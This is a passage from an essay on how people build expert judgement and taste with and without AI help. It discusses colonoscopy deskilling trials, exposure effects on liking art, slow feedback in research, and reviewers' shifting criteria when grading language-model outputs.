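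If the fall was real, it probably wasn't an ordinary loss of skill. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists came to rely on the software and became less motivated and focused without it. They cite one experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps (any growths on the bowel wall), and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy did not change, so the doctors may mainly have missed less serious growths.

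### The studies that followed

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. In June 2026 Norwegian researchers published a trial with a clearer sequence of events, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues). It followed 13 endoscopists who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The table shows the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

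| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Afterwards their rate looked higher than at the start, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the older patients in the last phase and other factors. By then the doctors had also been working for about 17 months longer, so they might have been expected to improve even without AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes the result uncertain. The doctors may have learned nothing from thousands of marked images, or too little for a trial this small to detect.

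The experienced endoscopists neither gained nor lost much, though their result is still compatible with a moderate fall, from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial also ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have missed mainly small ones. Another explanation, from Pedersen and colleagues, is that relying on AI weakens performance only while doctors still use it on other days. The Polish clinics kept switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using it altogether.

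A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms, so its endoscopists also worked both with and without the software. Their detection rate without AI did not decline over three years. Those who started with a rate of at least 25% kept improving in the rooms without AI, while those who started lower showed no significant change. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists and was not randomised. Doctors may improve for many reasons over three years, which could hide a small loss caused by AI.

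Beginners might benefit from training with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that AI in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. But they looked back at the records of only six endoscopists, some trained with AI and others without, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the result.

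### Judging first or seeing the answer first

A Go player who reviews a game has already chosen every move, so each score corrects a judgement the player has made. The grandmasters also chose their moves before they saw AlphaZero's. In a colonoscopy, the software marks a growth while the doctor is still looking. If the doctor then sees the growth, nobody can tell whether they would have noticed it without the software.

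The same difference would arise if the mint gave its clerks a lamp that turned red over counterfeits. A clerk who watched the lamp while sorting could sort the coins almost perfectly without looking at them. With the same coins, labels and lamp, a clerk who saw the light only after putting each coin on a pile would have to judge the coin first, and would then learn of every mistake while the coin was still there to examine.

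A trial in software engineering points to the same risk, though it did not test perceptual judgement. According to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic randomly assigned 52 engineers to do a basic coding task with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers with the assistant may have learned less because they could get a working answer without first attempting one, but the trial did not vary when the help came.

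In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that doctors regularly practice with the software off and have their performance checked separately with and without AI. They also argue that doctors who leave some of the searching to software may use their attention better, for example to expose more of the bowel wall. But the Polish endoscopists already worked without AI in almost half of their later colonoscopies. If their detection rate fell because of AI, practice without it did not prevent the fall. Without the software, they also got no feedback on what they missed.

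It might be better for the endoscopist to inspect a stretch of bowel alone, then switch on the software and look again. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues mention "cognitive-forcing" techniques, which make people think for themselves before they accept a suggestion, as a possible remedy. They say that researchers first need to find out whether the loss is real. Committing to an answer first takes time, and an endoscopist examining a patient has less of it than a Go player studying a position, so hospitals might have to do this kind of training with recorded examinations.

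None of the studies of Go, chess or colonoscopy isolates the effect of answering before, rather than after, seeing the AI's answer. Professional players study for hours at their own pace, want to beat rivals who have the same programs, and can try out alternatives on the board, whereas endoscopists use AI to do their job rather than to study. A fair test would give trainees the same images and the same AI answers, randomly assign half to answer first and half to see the AI's answer first, and test everyone on new images without AI some weeks later.

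Even when people answer first, an AI system can teach them much only if it is clearly better than they are. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no judgement, the AI is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the learner's. The next table shows how often the two would disagree over 2,000 cases, and how often each would be wrong when they did.

| Learner's accuracy | Disagreements | Learner wrong | AI wrong |
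|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 640 | 570 | 70 |
| 80% | 460 | 380 | 80 |
| 90% | 280 | 190 | 90 |
| 95% | 190 | 95 | 95 |

A beginner can safely treat almost every disagreement with the AI as a correction. A learner as accurate as the AI would be misled half the time by this, and needs another source, such as a laboratory test, to find out who was right. If the AI and the learner tend to misjudge the same cases, the AI will also confirm some of the learner's mistakes.

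This may partly explain why AI has taught Go professionals more than it has taught experienced endoscopists. The Go programs are so much stronger than any person that when they disagree with a player, the player is nearly always wrong. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors did not find more polyps even with the software on, so it probably had few of their mistakes to correct.

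## Judging quality when no right answer is recorded

The rules of Go determine who wins a game, but no such rules determine which piece of writing, research idea or chatbot answer is best. Similarly, the mint's laboratory can test whether a coin is counterfeit but not which of two designs for a new coin is better. Someone who judges designs all day sees many examples, but none are labelled with the right answer.

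People often call skill at this kind of judgement "taste". It is hard to study because researchers need another measure of quality to tell whether someone's taste has improved.

### A writer's reading lists

*Putting Perceptual Exposure to Practice*, on Cedric Chin's website Commoncog, describes how he tried to acquire taste through exposure. His method was to collect many short, varied examples of good work and spend no more than a couple of minutes on each, without analysing them. He wanted to get better at using stories to explain ideas, so he listed passages that he thought did this well. He planned to look back at his own writing about three months later.

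Commoncog's *An Update on Perceptual Exposure as Learning Technique* (2019) reports the results. Chin had begun to notice how other writers used stories, but he found it hard to use or even remember a technique until he had deliberately tried it. He also couldn't tell whether his writing had improved. He kept a paragraph if it felt good when he read it aloud, and the reading lists were supposed to change that feeling.

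Chin now recommends deliberate practice and gives exposure a secondary role, partly because, he argues, people can tell from the pain of practice that they are getting better. But effort is a poor measure of progress, as shown by the staff who wrongly believed their face-matching course had worked. The trial also had one participant and no comparison, and it mostly tested whether Chin could produce good stories. He may have become a better judge of them without becoming a better writer. *Developing taste*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who supervises students, treats judging and producing as separate skills. It cites a 1994 study in which people could fix errors that someone pointed out but failed to spot them on their own.

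Scott Young, who writes about learning, thinks practice plays only a supporting role in developing taste. He has met writers who attracted an audience within a year of starting, and infers that they already knew what good writing was. In his view, people learn this mostly by seeing good and bad examples and watching how someone with good taste reacts to them. But these writers are a select group, and most have probably read a great deal, so their success doesn't show which part of their experience mattered.

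Bad examples may be important. Chin's lists contained only work he admired. A clerk who has handled only genuine coins knows what they look like, but not which features forgers get wrong. Similarly, someone who has read only good essays may not learn that correct spelling doesn't set them apart, since many dull essays are also spelled correctly.

### Liking what one has seen before

Exposure can also change what people like without improving their judgement. The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. The psychologist James Cutting (2003) asked whether it helps keep some Impressionist paintings famous. He showed adults pairs of similar paintings by the same artist, and about 58% of the time they preferred the one that appeared more often in Cornell University's library books. Children aged six to nine, who had seen little art, had no such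 preference.

Cutting then tried to reverse the adults' preference. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed students paintings for about two seconds each, without comment. They saw the less published painting in each pair four times and the more published one once. Afterwards, 116 students chose the more published painting 48% of the time, compared with 57% in an earlier class that hadn't seen the slides. Cutting argues that if people were simply recognising quality, a few seconds of slides should not have changed their choices.

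Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, doubt that exposure has the same effect for every painting. They compared John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter, with Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw the paintings at different frequencies over seven weeks of classes, then rated 60 images on a 10-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it.

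The students' liking for the Millais paintings did not change significantly, according to the Tennessee account, but one of the researchers says in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* that it rose. The team explains the Kinkade result by saying that students who saw the paintings repeatedly had time to notice their garish colours and hackneyed imagery. If so, exposure without labels can teach people to tell better work from worse.

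The evidence for this is thin. Cutting, in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, replies that one painter can't represent all bad art and that a proper test needs at least two good painters and two bad ones. He does not deny that quality matters, and lists exposure among the things that keep paintings famous, along with museums and publicity.

Meskin and colleagues' search for more bad paintings also shows a weakness in their reasoning. They considered using the work of Armen Eloyan, whose paint handling a critic had called juvenile, but after a while they began to like it. They dropped Eloyan from the follow-up because, by their own criterion, people should come to like bad paintings less. If a study excludes every supposedly bad painting that people grow to like, it can't find that exposure makes people like bad paintings.

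Both experiments also tested people on pictures they had already seen, so neither measured transfer to new pictures, which taste requires. Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, points out that liking one painting by Alfred Sisley more after seeing it often implies nothing about how someone will judge other paintings, even other Sisleys. Repeated viewing also does not reliably make people like art more. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, found that repetition did not increase liking for abstract paintings, and that people found paintings less moving after three viewings.

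### Slow answers in research

Scientists get some feedback on their taste in ideas, but it comes slowly. Some AI researchers who train newcomers think of research taste as an intuition that improves with each outcome a person sees, much as a neural network improves with each training example. In their view, beginners lack taste mainly because they have seen too few outcomes. A researcher may learn within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months or years to learn whether a project was worth starting. People therefore learn to design experiments long before they learn to choose projects.

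Someone who starts two projects a year sees ten outcomes in five years, whereas Aycock's students judged 291 images in 44 minutes. Ten outcomes are also too few to reveal much about skill. Suppose half of all projects succeed. Someone who picks projects at random has a 17% chance of at least seven successes in ten. Someone with good taste, whose projects succeed 70% of the time, has a 15% chance of five or fewer.

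Each outcome also depends on luck and on how well people did the work, so a good idea can fail and a weak one succeed. And researchers rarely find out whether the ideas they rejected would have succeeded. Slow, one-sided feedback may partly explain why the journal editors in Gong and colleagues' study sorted research pitches only slightly better than junior researchers did.

### Reviewers who change their criteria

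People who review AI models' answers can read dozens in an hour, but often nobody has settled what a good answer is. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people who build products with language models as they graded a model's outputs good or bad. In most sessions, the model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other things in 100 tweets. A tool then turned each person's criteria into automatic checks and used the grades to choose among the checks.

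Five of the nine participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift. They conclude that people need criteria to grade outputs but have to find those criteria through grading.

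Some of the changes in the reviewers' criteria were probably learning. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one reviewer wanted the model to leave the name out, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Neither would have thought to specify this before seeing such an output. It is harder to interpret why reviewers relaxed the rule about proper nouns. They may have realised that an occasional extra word did no harm, or got used to the model's mistakes. The study didn't measure whether the later grades were better, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

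Hidden repeats can show whether a reviewer's standard has moved. Suppose a reviewer passes 20 answers and fails 20 on the first day, then grades the same 40 a week later without being told they are repeats. If the reviewer changes ten grades, five in each direction, the grading is inconsistent but no more lenient. If nine of the ten changes are from fail to pass, the standard has probably loosened, because random slips would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The repeats have to be hidden because reviewers try to be consistent with their earlier grades. One of Shankar's participants twice gave a bad grade for that reason alone.

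A second reviewer can help show whether the new standard is an improvement. If two people see the answers in different orders, don't talk to each other, and still arrive at the same new criteria, they have probably noticed something real. If each has instead become lenient about the faults they saw most often, they have probably just got used to those faults.

Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic called kappa:

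kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two reviewers who each pass half the answers would agree on 50% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Reviewers with a high kappa can still share a poor standard, such as favouring longer answers.

Later outcomes are the best check where they exist. If users come back with the same question after answers that only the newer, looser standard would pass, the reviewers have probably drifted. Whether or not the change was drift, the early and late grades mean different things, and a reward model trained on both would learn from contradictory labels. Reviewers can reduce the problem by reading a batch before they settle their criteria, then grading that batch again at the end. One of Shankar's participants suggested that everyone review at least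 20 outputs first.

### Trained writers and general readers

Reviewers may also differ from the people they are judging for. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers and three AI models from 2024 to imitate 50 famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers were students or graduates of leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and models got the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. The researchers then trained one of the models, GPT-4o, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

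The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The next table shows how often each group chose the AI passage, with kappa in brackets. The percentages for AI without the extra training are calculated from the researchers' odds ratios.

| Question and AI model | Trained writers | General readers |
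|---|---|---|
| Better written, AI without extra training | 27% (0.41) | 57% (0.08) |
| Better written, AI trained on the author's books | 58% (0.67) | 70% (0.12) |
| Closer to the author's style, AI without extra training | 29% (0.58) | 51% (0.10) |
| Closer to the author's style, AI trained on the author's books | 74% (0.54) | 80% (0.26) |

Before the extra training, the writers clearly preferred the human passages, while the general readers thought the AI passages were better written. Afterwards, both groups preferred the AI passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the same experiment with fewer general readers and reports larger margins. The writers preferred human work in 82.7% of pairs at first and AI work in 62% afterwards. These figures use the majority vote of three writers on each pair, which tends to be more one-sided than individual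 choices.

The two groups gave different reasons. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, and often said a passage was easier to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) estimated which features of a text best predicted each reader's rankings and found a similar division. One group, mostly lay readers, gave weight to readability and varied language. Lay readers may therefore be using different criteria from experts, rather than applying the same ones badly.

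The writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Years of reading and criticism may have given them a common standard, or people with similar tastes may choose the same programmes. The study can't separate these explanations. Part of the standard was a dislike of typical AI prose. An automatic detector recognised 97% of the AI passages written without the extra training and only 3% of those written with it. When the AI had not had the extra training, writers were less likely to choose passages that the detector rated as more machine-like, while the rating had much less effect on general readers' choices. The writers may have been recognising AI, like Russell's experts, or they may dislike clichés whoever writes them.

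The human passages were imitations by early-career writers, so the experiment doesn't show that AI writes better than famous authors. The writers also worked from 20 samples, while the trained model had each author's complete works.

Interviews with 21 of the writers showed how easily people can mistake a label of authorship for a label of quality. Many lost confidence in their taste when they learned that they had preferred AI passages. But they had learned only who wrote the passages. Their judgement of quality may have been right, and the news only contradicted a belief that AI could not write that well.

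### Substitutes for labels

A learner can create labels by predicting something that will soon become known. A student can write down which of two experiments they expect a mentor to choose, and why, before asking, and can predict a paper's results before reading them. The student then gets a correction within minutes instead of years. None of the studies described here tests this method on research taste. The best support is indirect. Immediate feedback helped people match faces and recognise AI text, and AI models learned to predict journal tiers from labelled pitches. Researchers also seldom publish failed projects, so a student who learns only from papers will see too many successes.

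Learners get more detailed feedback when they compare their own attempt with a strong one. Chin's preferred example is Benjamin Franklin, who summarised articles from the English periodical *The Spectator*, rewrote them from his summaries and compared the results with the originals. This let him see specific weaknesses without a teacher. But people tell this story because Franklin became a successful writer, and nobody knows how many others tried the method and gave up. The four grandmasters who improved after seeing AlphaZero's solutions did something similar, though that study was also tiny. In writing, a difference from the original is not always a fault, so the learner still has to judge which differences matter.

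Learners can also judge other people's work. *Developing taste* cites studies in which students improved by assessing their classmates, and others in which expert examples improved the accuracy of students' judgements more than written criteria did. It also cites research suggesting that comparing pieces draws learners' attention to deeper features before they can produce expert work themselves. The essay suggests judging dozens of pieces, including AI-generated ones, but presents the claim that this speeds up learning as a hypothesis. Learners would still need some verdict to check their judgements against.

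When no right answer is recorded, a mentor can supply a verdict. *Developing taste* recommends trying to copy a mentor's taste, making or choosing something by that standard, and asking the mentor how close it came. The feedback is quick and fairly consistent, but it is one person's opinion, so the learner will also pick up the mentor's mistakes. A student with two mentors could write down a prediction of each one's verdict. Where the mentors disagree, the student will learn that the question is open.
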